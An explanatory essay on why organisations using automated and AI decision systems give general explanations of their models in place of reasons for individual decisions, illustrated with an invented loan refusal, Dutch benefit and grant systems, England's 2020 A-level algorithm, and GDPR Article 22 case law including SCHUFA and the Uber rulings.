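# How organisations that use AI can give general explanations instead of reasons for individual decisions

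## General explanations and reasons for one decision

Banks, employers, schools and public agencies use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit, and sometimes who is accused of cheating in an exam. People who are turned down or accused often ask why. The organisation can give a general explanation of its system, covering what data the model learned from, how well it predicts and who supervises it. It can also give reasons for the individual decision by naming the facts in the person's file that counted against them and explaining how they affected the result. A general explanation can be long and detailed without including any of these reasons.

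The *deployer* is the organisation that uses an AI system to make or support decisions about people, and is often not the firm that built it. The *decision subject* is the person the decision is about. A *general explanation* is a statement of how the system works or why the deployer uses it, and is the same for every decision subject. A *case-level reason* is a statement of which facts about the decision subject led to the outcome, and how, in enough detail for that person to check and dispute it. *Deflection* means answering a demand for a case-level reason with a general explanation, whether or not anyone intends to evade.

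*What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), makes nearly the same distinction. It separates process-based explanations, which show that an organisation governed its AI system well, from outcome-based explanations, which clarify the result of one particular decision. The ICO wants organisations to consider both. The guidance is part of the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI*, which has been under review since a new data law passed in June 2025.

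### Accountability in three steps

Most arguments that people need the reasons for individual decisions appeal to accountability, a word applied to almost anything good about an institution. The political scientist Mark Bovens thought it had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he defines it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which usually has three steps.

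1. The actor gives an account: it informs the forum about its conduct, and explains and justifies that conduct.
2. The forum can ask questions, about whether the information is adequate or whether the conduct was legitimate.
3. The forum can pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

Bovens does not count information for the general public as an account, because an account goes to a specific forum that can respond. Transparency alone is not enough for the same reason. Bovens also requires that the actor could face consequences, even if nobody ever imposes any, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. Consequences range from fines to bad publicity, and they include the forum's power to block or amend the decision.

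In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making* (2022), Johnson calls this definition a careful statement of a consensus view and complains that the debate about algorithms has mostly ignored it. People in that debate treat opacity as the problem and transparency as the cure, so they focus on the account and give little thought to who gets to question it.

Bovens was writing about European governance, and the forums he had in mind were parliaments, courts, auditors and journalists. His account needs extending to include a refused loan applicant. Cooper, Moss, Laufer and colleagues (2022) do this in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, where they argue that people who have suffered harm, or their representatives, deserve a place in the forum. For a loan, the bank is the actor, the forum consists of the applicant and whoever hears her complaint, and the consequence she cares about is a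 changed decision.

A general explanation does harm here because the steps depend on each other, and she can only question what the bank has told her. If the bank says that its model is accurate and fair, she can ask whether that is true. She has no way to pursue that question, and even a convincing "yes" would not settle whether her refusal was correct, because an accurate model is still wrong about some people.

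### One refusal and four true statements

In an invented case, a woman applies for a loan, and the bank's model estimates the probability that she will repay at 0.66. The bank lends only above 0.70, so it refuses her. Her file records three late payments, but she made only one. With one late payment on file and everything else unchanged, the estimate would be 0.74 and the bank would lend.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) has notation that fits this case. x̃ is the facts on file, x is the true facts, and p̂ is the model's estimate. The bank approves when p̂(x̃) > 0.70. Here p̂(x̃) = 0.66 and p̂(x) = 0.74, so the bank refuses only because the facts on file differ from the true ones.

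The bank could tell her any of the following.

| Statement | What the bank tells her | Why it is true | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model description | "Our model estimates repayment from the histories of many past customers." | The model does work this way. | Form a view of the system. |
| Score | "Your score was below our threshold." | 0.66 is less than 0.70. | Learn that the estimate sank the application. |
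| Main factor | "Late payments weighed most." | Late payments lowered her estimate more than anything else on file. | Pay on time, or go looking for her file. |
| Case-level reason | "Your file records three late payments, which gave 0.66. One would have given 0.74." | It matches the file and the model. | Spot the error, prove the true number and show that it reverses the result. |

All four are honest. The model description would be the same for applicants the bank approved, so nothing in it can be wrong about her in particular. The score statement fits every applicant who fell short of the threshold. Adding the figures would tell her that she came close, but not what lowered her score. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) gives almost the same example, of a person who learns that her risk score was 0.73 but can neither verify it nor test an alternative. In Stewart's survey of 168 legal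 cases about algorithmic decisions, a score without a threshold or factors served people about as badly as no explanation. One researcher coded all the cases, so this finding is only suggestive.

The main-factor statement deserves the most attention because it sounds like a reason. It is about her, names something real, and matches her memory of paying late once, so she will probably accept it. But it leaves out the number of late payments on her file, three, which would have startled her. She might still order a copy of her credit file and find the error, but that would be through her own diligence, and she still wouldn't know whether she was refused the loan because of the two extra late payments.

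From the case-level reason, she can see that the bank recorded "three" when the true figure was one, which she can prove with statements from her lender. She can also see that the error changed the decision, because "one would have given 0.74". If the correction had raised her result only to 0.69, the refusal would have stood despite the error. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a decision is contestable by the decision maker's own standards if the model is sound, the person can prove that her true details differ from the recorded ones, and the model would decide differently on the true details. The bank could avoid this conclusion by denying that the model is sound, but it would then be rejecting the model it uses to make lending decisions.

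The refusal is wrong only in the sense that the bank's own rule, applied to the correct facts about her, called for a loan. An estimate of 0.74 still leaves roughly a one-in-four chance that she won't repay.

Errors like hers are fairly common. In a 2012 study of credit-report accuracy, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had consumers check their reports and dispute any errors. A fifth of them got at least one report changed. Credit scores changed for 13%, and 5% had errors that might have affected whether they got credit or on what terms. According to the *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), people filed about 5.8 million complaints about credit and consumer reports in 2025, most often about incorrect information. That figure is harder to interpret because, the bureau says, credit repair firms use its complaint system heavily.

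### Contestation and recourse

After a refusal, she can challenge the decision as wrong and ask for its reversal (*contestation*), or accept it as correct and change her circumstances to get a different one later (*recourse*). The ICO's guidance lists both among the purposes of giving reasons, under the headings "challenging a decision" and "changing behaviour".

Recourse and contestation call for different information. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes recourse as cooperative, because the person assumes the decision was sound and wants to know how to get a better outcome. Contestation is adversarial, because she suspects an error that the deployer may not want to find. Both differ from what Huang and Grote call justification, which concerns whether using the model is defensible for the whole population. General explanations are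 useful for justification, since an applicant can't audit a credit model and can reasonably want assurance that competent people have. But while developers and deployers have to show that the model is reliable, the decision subject has to detect the error in her own case, which is hard if she has seen only the model description.

In the loan example, the main-factor statement steers the applicant towards recourse. She resolves to pay on time, waits a year and applies again, but her file still wrongly includes two late payments from somebody else's record.

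A *counterfactual explanation*, a statement of what would have had to be different for the model's output to change, can mislead her in the same way. It may well be true that the bank would have lent to her if she had earned more, but if the bank tells her that, she will look for a better-paid job. Huang and Grote discuss a similar case, in which a mortgage applicant called Aisha has a bank that has recorded her debt-to-income ratio wrongly. A counterfactual about the ratio would alert her to the error, since she can calculate the ratio herself, but the bank might give her one of the many other true counterfactuals instead. They suggest that the bank take the much simpler step of asking Aisha whether the record is right, and rerun the application if it isn't.

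Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that is enough to trigger a review from evidence that is enough to overturn the decision. A letter from the applicant's lender confirming one late payment should trigger a review. The letter and the figure of 0.74 together should be enough to overturn the refusal.

She also needs somewhere to take it. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, point out that contestability requires routes for challenging a decision and processes for reviewing it, as well as an explanation. Stewart's list of the ways a challenge can fail follows Bovens's steps fairly closely. The person may get no reason, or one she cannot verify. She may have evidence but no forum to hear it, or a forum with no standards for deciding. She may also win, but nobody corrects the record.

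ProPublica (2026) reported a case that stopped partway through this process. Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, found her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan on her credit report, and her score fell by about 85 points. She sent the credit bureaus documents showing that the debt wasn't hers. After she complained to the CFPB, all three replied that they had verified the debt as hers, and none addressed the documents. The case didn't involve a lending model, but the pattern is the same, because a bureau could tell anyone that it had verified a debt.

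The invented applicant has one advantage, which is that her dispute is about a number she can prove. Other people will object that the model never considered the most important fact. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating who has handwritten notes and earlier drafts. A reason for the individual decision also helps the student, though less directly, because she can work out what the school left out once she knows what it relied on.

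### Where the account stops

When does a deployer give only the model description, the score or the main factor? Does it choose to stop there, or is this a by-product of how it builds systems, writes letters and handles complaints? What would make it give the reason for the individual decision?

Reasons for a single decision ordinarily leave out some detail. The CFPB publishes a sample letter for lenders that refuse applicants because of a credit score. The letter first describes the model, explaining that its point values come from the repayment histories of large numbers of customers. It then tells the applicant that she did not score enough points, and ends its reasons with a list of the main factors, such as "type of occupation" and "insufficient credit experience". US rules require lenders to disclose the principal reasons for a refusal, but the CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment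 for 1002.9*, adds that a creditor "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. On that approach, "late payments" would seem to be enough, without a number.

A lender that copies the sample letter isn't hiding anything. In the loan example, the bank believes its file, which records three late payments, so it has no particular reason to work out what the model would have given for one. The full reason for the decision may therefore emerge only if the bank shows the applicant the recorded number of late payments, she objects, and the bank runs the model again. A bank that sends one letter and takes no questions will never produce the figure of 0.74, even if its staff are honest.

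Dan Davies, who wrote *The Unaccountability Machine*, uses the term "accountability sink" for arrangements in which responsibility for a decision is lost. In *the plurality of accountability (sinks)*, Davies argues that managers create some of them on purpose to protect themselves, while others result from making decisions at industrial scale. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed blaming the computer as one of four barriers to accountability, and Cooper (2024), in *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness*, describes people doing so "misleadingly or mistakenly". Huang and Grote note that deployers have a motive to blame the computer misleadingly, since an exposed error can damage trust in them or bring a legal claim.

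An applicant cannot tell whether a deployer is withholding the reason for her decision or never produced one, because she gets the same letter either way. If the deployer is withholding it on purpose, the remedy is a duty to give the reason and a penalty for failing to. A deployer that never produces reasons for individual decisions needs a system that keeps the recorded facts and can rerun a decision, and somebody with the time to do it. A legal duty may prompt it to build that system, but Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, covers only *solely automated decisions*, those made without meaningful human involvement. Philosophers also dispute whether people are owed a reason for their own case at all.

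## How judgement moves from caseworkers to system designers

Officials who met the public in person used to make many of the decisions that organisations now automate. In a 1980 book, the political scientist Michael Lipsky called these officials, who include welfare workers, police officers and tax inspectors, street-level bureaucrats. They have a good deal of freedom in how they apply the rules, and they need it because rules are vague, cases vary, and nobody has time to look into every case fully. Lipsky argued that their decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out". For example, if the police never fine drivers who are slightly over the speed limit, the limit they enforce is higher than the one on the sign.

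Caseworkers' discretion worried people who cared about democratic control, since nobody elects a welfare worker. But it has an advantage for someone who is refused a benefit, because she or an appeal body can ask the official who weighed her circumstances what counted against her.

Mark Bovens, whose definition of accountability requires that somebody can ask such questions, also studied how computers were replacing these officials. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes the change in two Dutch organisations, one that paid student grants and one that collected traffic fines.

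### Student grants and speeding fines

Dutch grant officials once knew most of their students and judged for themselves how gifted and how poor each one was. When shopkeepers kept poor accounts, officials estimated their incomes. In the mid-1960s the department began using computers, at first to store records and print the officials' decisions. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, so officials had to fit students into fixed categories. By the early 1980s the computer generated a proposed decision for each case, and the official pressed a button to accept it. Bovens and Zouridis call this kind of organisation a screen-level bureaucracy.

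A 1986 law made the arrangement formal. Clerks typed in the students' forms, and the computer decided each application and printed the letter. A person assessed the application only if the student lodged an objection. From about 1996 students increasingly entered their own data, and the agency took the rest from the tax authorities and municipalities. The agency's staff now mostly built and maintained the system. Bovens and Zouridis call this kind of organisation a system-level bureaucracy.

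The change came all at once for traffic fines. Until 1990, a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could reduce the fine, and a judge could ask why the driver had been in a hurry. Then cameras began to photograph number plates, and a central agency's computers sent out the fines. Driving 15 km/h over the limit now carried a fixed fine, whatever the circumstances. Under the new law, prosecutors could no longer reduce a fine if the driver proved that a traffic sign was missing. At first, the penalty notice didn't include the agency's telephone number.

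The speeding driver still gets a good reason for the decision in her case, because the notice can state the car, the place and the speed, all of which she can check. But she no longer deals with anyone who has the authority to decide that the missing sign matters.

Somebody still has to decide what a vague legal term means and which records count. System designers, lawyers and IT specialists now do this in advance, for everyone at once. The designers of the student grant system built one reading of the travel expense rules into the software. An administrative court later rejected that reading. The software had repeated the mistake in every case it applied to, whereas an official who misread the rules would have got only her own cases wrong. Help desk staff had not chosen the reading and could not change it, so they could only tell a student what the policy was. A bank employee in the invented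 loan case is in the same position, because the bank set its threshold of 0.70 before the applicant applied.

Bovens and Zouridis saw gains in this shift, since the computer, unlike a caseworker, "will not look out the window" to see whether a student has arrived by car. They also worried about rigidity, and proposed hardship clauses and a guarantee that staff would assess a person's situation on request. But they accepted that in a large welfare state it is "no longer feasible in each concrete case" to give a satisfactory answer about why the law and its application are just. They wanted openness about the system instead, including public access to its decision trees.

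In effect, this is an argument from scale for general explanations, and it is a fairly good one for simple rules. A student who can read the decision tree and knows her income can work out what her grant should be, but she can't do this with a model that combines dozens of factors using weights learned from data.

### The reassessment of 2020

*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) found that the change had gone further. Computers made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014 and decided about 90% of the 11 million tax returns submitted each year. When a child turned 6 or 12, the benefit changed automatically, and parents received the underlying decision only if they asked for it.

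They also describe how the reasons in officials' decisions turned into "standard blocks of text" when the computers were still little more than word processors. Reasons therefore became standardised while people were still making the decisions.

An organisation can lose track of the reasons for its decisions without using machine learning. The child benefit and tax systems applied fixed formulas to data from other organisations, which most people would not call AI. Yet Zouridis and colleagues describe the decision rules as "virtually untraceable". Programmers had added to the old software for years, and even IT experts could no longer separate the rules from the rest of it.

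Sharing data can also make decisions harder to explain. Other agencies use the tax authorities' figure for a person's income to determine what she gets. If the figure is wrong, an agency that refuses her can accurately tell her that her registered income is too high, but be unable to say where the figure came from. The error may also be hard to correct. In the systems that Zouridis and colleagues studied, staff who withdrew a decision sometimes could not delete the code that recorded it, and could only add a note that it was wrong.

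These findings come from a few large Dutch agencies that handle routine cases in bulk. Zouridis and colleagues make no claim about schools, courts or social work. They studied how agencies process cases and say little about what staff tell people who ask for reasons.

### Unusual cases

Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019) explain in *Street–Level Algorithms* that an official who meets an unusual case can consider what the rule is for and adjust her understanding of it before she decides. When an algorithm meets a case its designers did not foresee, it applies the decision boundary it already has, often with high confidence. Its developers can adjust that boundary only afterwards, usually because somebody has complained.

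Alkhatib and Bernstein give the example of Facebook's ban on nudity. After mothers protested in 2008 about the removal of breastfeeding photographs, the company allowed them, and its moderators then had to decide whether a picture still counted as breastfeeding if the baby wasn't feeding. They argued about such cases and worked out a rule as they went. Facebook later used software to detect nudity, and the software removed some of these photographs based on its training. YouTube's software similarly withheld advertising income from videos with "transgender" in the title. When the creators removed the word and changed nothing else, the same videos earned money normally. Alkhatib and Bernstein argue that more training data would not have prevented this kind of error, because culture keeps changing and some combinations of circumstances are too rare to appear in any data.

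The timing affects whether an organisation can give reasons, as well as how accurate its decisions are. An official who rethinks a rule has to work out why it does or doesn't fit the person in front of her, which gives her most of the reason for her decision in that case. If the software never considered the unusual fact, the organisation has no such reasoning to report. Alkhatib and Bernstein suggest showing people the cases the system treats as similar to theirs, so that a YouTuber could see which videos the software had grouped with hers and explain how hers differs.

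Their argument is about what officials can do, but many officials apply rules mechanically. They also describe classifiers whose boundaries stay fixed between rounds of training. A deployer could now have a language model read an applicant's letter and flag any unusual circumstances before anyone decides the case. This would help the applicant only if someone had the authority to depart from the rule.

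### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2013 to 2019 the Dutch tax authorities used a risk classification model to check applications for childcare and rent benefits. Each month the model scored new and changed applications by how likely they were to contain errors, and staff reviewed some of the highest-scoring ones. Staff always made the final decision, which affects whether data protection law treats it as automated. In the wider childcare benefits affair, which came to public attention in 2018, the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and many had to repay large sums at once. The government resigned over the affair in 2021.

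The reviewing officials did not know why the model had picked a particular family. They could not see the information behind an individual score, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), which draws on government and parliamentary documents.

The ministry later had trouble explaining the scores too. In a letter to parliament, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), the junior finance minister, explained that analysts chose which indicators to offer the model, which recalculated their weights as staff added new examples of correct and incorrect applications. The weights could therefore differ from month to month. The effect of one indicator could also depend on another. Two people registered at an address might be a parent and child, or two adults without children, so the model linked the number of people registered to the number of children living there. The minister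 concluded that nobody could state the effect of a single indicator on the risk score over time.

This conclusion is narrow, because an analyst with one month's version of the model and that month's data could in principle have changed one fact about a family and run the score again, as the bank could in the loan example. The agency would have had to keep both the model and the data, and its later research refers to an earlier analysis of why a reconstruction was not possible.

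One of the indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found this unlawful and discriminatory in its 2020 report *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. In 2017 the tax authorities had told the regulator that they did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. In 2019 the director of the benefits office admitted that its answers had been incorrect or incomplete. The reviewing officials probably did not know that nationality was an indicator either. The agency later found no nationality data in a sample of case files, so an official reading one of them could not have told a parent that her nationality had raised her score.

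Parents also wanted to know why their benefits had been cut. Officials had a reason to give, because they had made this decision themselves. Until October 2019 the agency applied the rules so strictly that a family could lose the whole benefit over a missing document or a small unpaid part of the parent's own contribution. Yet Amnesty International reports that when parents asked which information was wrong or what evidence was missing, the authorities consistently refused to clarify. The model did not prevent them from answering, since an official could have written "we have no signature on your childcare contract" without knowing anything about risk scores.

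*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the benefits agency's own study of the manual reviews, supports this reading. The model selected almost 93,000 applications, and staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60–70% of them. People lodged 3,700 objections, about one for every 25 applications selected. The agency compared 1,200 of the selected applications with 1,200 that it had picked for checking in other ways, and found no sign that staff treated the applications the model selected more harshly.

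It did find that staff seldom sent reminders. In 600 childcare cases that the model selected, 221 people gave no reply or an incomplete one when the agency asked for information, and only 71 of them got a reminder. In the comparison group the figure was 14 out of 197. When staff didn't send a reminder, they went straight to reducing or stopping the benefit.

The agency's own employees coded the files, although two outside professors checked the design and results. The comparison group for rent benefit was unsuitable. Nobody judged whether the individual decisions were right, and the low number of objections is no evidence that they were, because people would also object rarely if they did not know what to object to.

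Because the selection system was a black box, nobody could tell a family how it had been selected, and the use of nationality stayed hidden. Accounts of the affair often focus on this, but the harsh rules and the silence about missing documents were the agency's own policy, which also affected people it had selected by other means.

### England's A-level grades in 2020

In the summer of 2020, with exams cancelled because of the pandemic, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to award A-levels, the qualifications that decide most university places. Teachers submitted a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. For most classes the model used only the ranking. It set the share of students in a school who would get grade *k* in a subject at roughly

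C_k + r(q_k − p_k)

Here C_k is the share of the school's students who got that grade in recent years. q_k is the share expected from this year's class, given its previous exam results, and p_k is the share expected from those earlier classes, given theirs. r is the fraction of this year's students whose previous results could be matched. The model then gave out grades in order of rank, with a further adjustment to keep national results steady. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades.

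Suppose the formula allowed 10% of a class of 20 to get the top grade. Without the national adjustment, the two highest-ranked students would get it and the third would not, however good her work was. Ofqual chose this rule months before anyone knew how the students would be ranked.

Ofqual published the method in a report of more than 300 pages on results day, 13 August. The model had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades. The report was unusually complete as a general explanation, and a student who knew her rank could have used it to explain her own grade fairly precisely. But that explanation would have consisted of her place in the ranking and other people's results. Students could not appeal for themselves, but their schools could appeal if someone had used the wrong data or failed to follow the procedure, or if past results were a poor guide to an unusual class. Schools could not appeal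 on the ground that a student's work deserved a better grade.

The government promised that schools could also appeal using mock exam results. Ofqual published the criteria for these appeals on 15 August and withdrew them within hours. On 17 August, after protests, students received their teachers' grades, or the model's grades where those were higher. Nobody had re-examined individual cases, so a student whom the model had treated unfairly got the same remedy as one whose teacher had been too generous.

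### Caseworkers who still decide

Several studies have found that staff keep more discretion than the move to system-level bureaucracy implies. For *From satisficing to artificing*, Thea Snow (2021) interviewed 13 child welfare practitioners in Britain and the United States about tools that raise warnings or give risk scores. Nine said they combined the tool with their own judgement, some ignored it, and few deferred to it. One said, "I'm not going to take what the tool says as gospel".

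That practitioner was one of five, out of 13 interviewed, who had not yet used the tool and were predicting their own behaviour. The other eight were describing theirs, and people may be less independent of a score than they think. Bovens and Zouridis were also writing about agencies that process routine cases in bulk, and left work like child welfare out of their argument. Snow's interviews show that the argument doesn't extend easily to social work, but they are not evidence against it for the agencies it was meant to cover.

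Even when caseworkers still use their judgement, they may not be able to give a complete reason for a decision. A social worker who reopens a case because of a high score can explain what she found when she looked again, but she can't explain why the score was high unless the tool also shows what produced it. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) examines the related problem of how such tools can damage the fairness of the decision-making process, apart from any effect on the outcome.

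Caseworkers can also keep some discretion. Zouridis and colleagues cite research by Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that staff in automated agencies could still interpret cases and that the systems concealed this. If a clerk decides how to classify someone's irregular earnings and the computer does the rest, the decision letter will probably report the computer's calculation and leave out the clerk's choice, which may be the part worth disputing.

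### Whether officials gave better reasons

Caseworkers' personal judgement could be unfair. The Dutch officials who knew their students personally gave women smaller grants than men, on the theory that women could sew their own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education. According to Zouridis and colleagues, the Netherlands had no independent judge for such administrative matters until the end of the 1980s, so a student who was given a bad reason had few ways to challenge it.

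Officials can also be wrong about their own reasons. Snow gave the practitioners an imaginary case of a boy the tool had rated as low risk, and told them that a week earlier an almost identical case had been closed although the child was being abused. Several said they would now be more cautious, and some admitted that worry, or something subconscious, was affecting them. The caution may have been sensible, but a practitioner who wrote up that decision would probably cite the boy's poor school attendance and not mention the earlier case.

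So human officials were no better on consistency, and perhaps no better on honesty, but they gave reasons that people could challenge. "She can sew" was a claim about one student, who could reply that she couldn't, or that sewing should have nothing to do with her grant, though whether her reply helped depended on who heard it.

An automated system can still give reasons for individual decisions. A computer that calculates a grant from recorded income could print the income, the rule and the result every time, more reliably than a busy official would, but only if its designers build it to do so.

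In *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy*, Roehl and Crompvoets (2025) show that system designers explain decisions in different ways. They studied four areas of Danish administration between October 2019 and December 2020, through interviews, documents and observation. In all four, decision letters used standard text or reasons generated by the system, which made them formally complete. Farmers who applied for subsidies often got 10 to 15 pages of detailed text and maps about their own land. Roehl and Crompvoets judged these pages incomprehensible to the average recipient, so even reasons specific to a case can fail to explain the decision when they are too long.

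The property tax authorities did better. Their model valued each home by comparing it with 15 nearby properties, using more than 100 pieces of data. They designed a letter that described the most important differences between the home and its neighbours, with further details online. Owners could also see the data and correct some of it before the decision. A head of department said that more aggressive machine learning would have been more accurate, but "we have chosen this because we can explain it". The system was still being introduced, so it is evidence of what designers can do, but not yet of whether owners could use the explanations to win disputes.

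The same study suggests why few agencies make that choice. Managers often did not know they were formally responsible for automated decisions, and tended to assume the IT department was. One manager in illness benefits, where most decisions were fully automated, described struggling to oversee their quality and asked, "Do you [actually] have to?"

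## When the duty to explain applies

In the European Union, a deployer's duty to explain a decision made by software depends largely on Article 22 of the GDPR. It restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Profiling means using personal data to assess or predict something about a person, such as whether she will repay a loan. For these decisions, other articles of the GDPR require the deployer to tell the person about the decision and give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The deployer does not have this duty for other decisions, even if it relied heavily on a model.

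Article 15 entitles people to a copy of the personal data that an organisation holds about them, however it made its decision. The woman in the invented loan case could use this right to discover that her file records three late payments. But unless Article 22 covers the bank's refusal, these rules do not oblige the bank to explain how the late payments led to that decision.

### The conditions and the exceptions

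*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) sets out three conditions that must all hold: the organisation has made a decision, it based that decision solely on automated processing, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Cancelling a contract or refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. It is less clear what counts as similarly significant. A recital, an explanatory paragraph that precedes the articles of an EU law, gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without human intervention.

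A decision that meets all three conditions is unlawful unless an exception applies. The deployer may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she has given explicit consent. When the deployer relies on contract or consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards. Dutch law, for example, lets organisations automate decisions that don't involve profiling when this is necessary for a legal duty or a public task, which would cover much of the routine work on student grants and child benefit. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

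A bank that relies on one of these exceptions must still give information about the logic. It avoids that duty only if Article 22 does not cover its decision, so it could defend itself by arguing that any one of the three conditions was not met. In the loan example, the bank could argue that the estimate of 0.66 was only information and that the decision came later. It could have an employee confirm every refusal and argue that a person decided. If the applicant had asked only for a slightly higher overdraft, it could argue that the refusal hardly affected her. If a credit bureau had calculated the score, the bank and the bureau could each tell her to ask the other.

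### Scores that lenders rely on

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with that last arrangement in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit bureau that scores people's creditworthiness and supplies the scores to lenders and other businesses. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her, and asked it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores. It would not disclose which details it had taken into account or how much each one counted, because it regarded this as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information, and that its customers made the decisions.

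The court in Wiesbaden that heard her case saw that this could leave her with nobody to ask for an explanation. The lender had made the decision but generally would not know how the score had been calculated, while SCHUFA, which did know, said it had not made any decision.

The Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when a bank or other recipient "draws strongly" on it. The court interpreted "decision" broadly, partly because a narrow reading would have made Article 22 easy to get around. As Rijo notes, Article 22 therefore covers credit bureaus as well as lenders.

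The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. The EU's data protection authorities had read it the same way in their 2017 guidelines. On this reading, a bank needs an exception before it automates its refusals, and a regulator can act against the bank even if no applicant has objected.

The Court did not say how much a lender must rely on a score to be drawing strongly on it. The question was fairly easy here because the Wiesbaden court had reported that lenders almost always refused consumer loans when the score was too low. It would be harder if a lender's staff approved 30 out of every 100 low-scoring applicants after looking at the applicants' other documents. The bureau may not know how often its customers do this, and the applicant certainly won't. So a bureau can no longer reply that scores are never decisions, but it can still say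 that it doesn't know how a particular bank used an applicant's score. Somebody would then have to get the evidence from the bank.

The ruling also concerned a company that calculates scores itself, whereas many vendors sell software that a bank runs on its own data. The bank is then normally the *controller*, the GDPR's term for the organisation that determines why and how to process personal data, and it owes the applicant the information. It cannot pass this duty to the vendor because the vendor built the model. The vendor usually owes the applicant nothing directly, but it may be the only one who knows how the model works. In that case, the bank can't give the applicant the information she is entitled to unless its contract lets it obtain what it needs from the vendor.

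The SCHUFA ruling is less helpful to the person affected when a score determines whom staff investigate. A parent in the Dutch childcare benefits affair would have to show that officials drew strongly on the risk score when they cut her benefit, and the agency's own study of the manual reviews provides little evidence of this. She might have a better case arguing that being selected for investigation significantly affected her in itself, because it usually led to a cut. The ruling does not settle whether that argument would succeed.

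### The Uber and Ola judgments

Eight months before SCHUFA, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered what an employee must do for a decision to count as human. Drivers from Britain and Portugal had sued Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, in the Netherlands, where both companies had European offices. Uber had removed some of the drivers from its platform for suspected fraud. Other drivers wanted to know how the companies' systems assigned rides and calculated pay.

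Uber argued in the fraud cases that people had made the decisions. It said that its software flagged suspicious behaviour, employees in a specialist risk team in Kraków investigated, and two of them had to agree before Uber removed a driver. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this account in 2021 and found that Article 22 did not apply.

On 4 April 2023 the Court of Appeal largely reversed that result. It found that Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and that the drivers had no opportunity to give those employees their side. It therefore regarded the employees' part in the decisions as little more than symbolic.

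Both courts considered much the same procedure, in which people in an office reviewed cases that the software had flagged. The District Court was satisfied with a description of the procedure, but the Court of Appeal wanted to know whether the reviewers could reach a different conclusion. It could learn little about that from the number of signatures.

The appeal judges also counted more effects as significant. The District Court had already applied Article 22 to Ola's automatic deductions from drivers' pay. The Court of Appeal extended it to Ola's scores estimating how likely a driver was to commit fraud, and to its profiles of drivers' earnings. It also found that Uber's automated systems for assigning rides and setting pay affected drivers significantly. A single ride makes little difference to a driver's income, but she depends on the system that assigns her rides throughout the day.

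### The Uber fine

In France, the human rights organisation Ligue des droits de l'Homme submitted complaints from a separate group of 171 Uber drivers to the data protection authority, the CNIL. Because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, the case went to the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, which fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026.

The case concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber automatically suspended drivers when it suspected fraud or when their customer ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. The Dutch authority found that Uber had broken the prohibition in Article 22 and had told drivers too little about its automated decisions. Uber has since stopped the violations,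 according to the summary.

The Court of Appeal had found that the human reviewers' role was symbolic, but the Dutch authority found no reviewers at all. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to "the complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". The effects were significant because a driver with a blocked account cannot take rides and so loses income.

Uber has appealed the decision. According to Sterling's Reuters article, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that drivers could dispute them, and that it did not permanently deactivate those accounts without human review. It denies ever having automated permanent deactivations, including those for low ratings. It also considers the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only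 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

Whether a computer permanently removed drivers with low ratings is a factual dispute that Uber's internal records should resolve. How short the suspensions were bears on whether their effects were significant, but an average length would not settle that for every driver. Losing an afternoon's work may not be a significant effect, while being unable to work for two weeks probably is.

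Uber's argument is weaker if it relies on the driver's opportunity to dispute a suspension. Article 22 gives people a right to human intervention as a safeguard when a deployer may lawfully automate a decision. If a person reviews the case only after the driver complains, the software still made the original decision, and the driver has been without income in the meantime. Uber would still need to show that one of the exceptions allowed it to automate the suspension.

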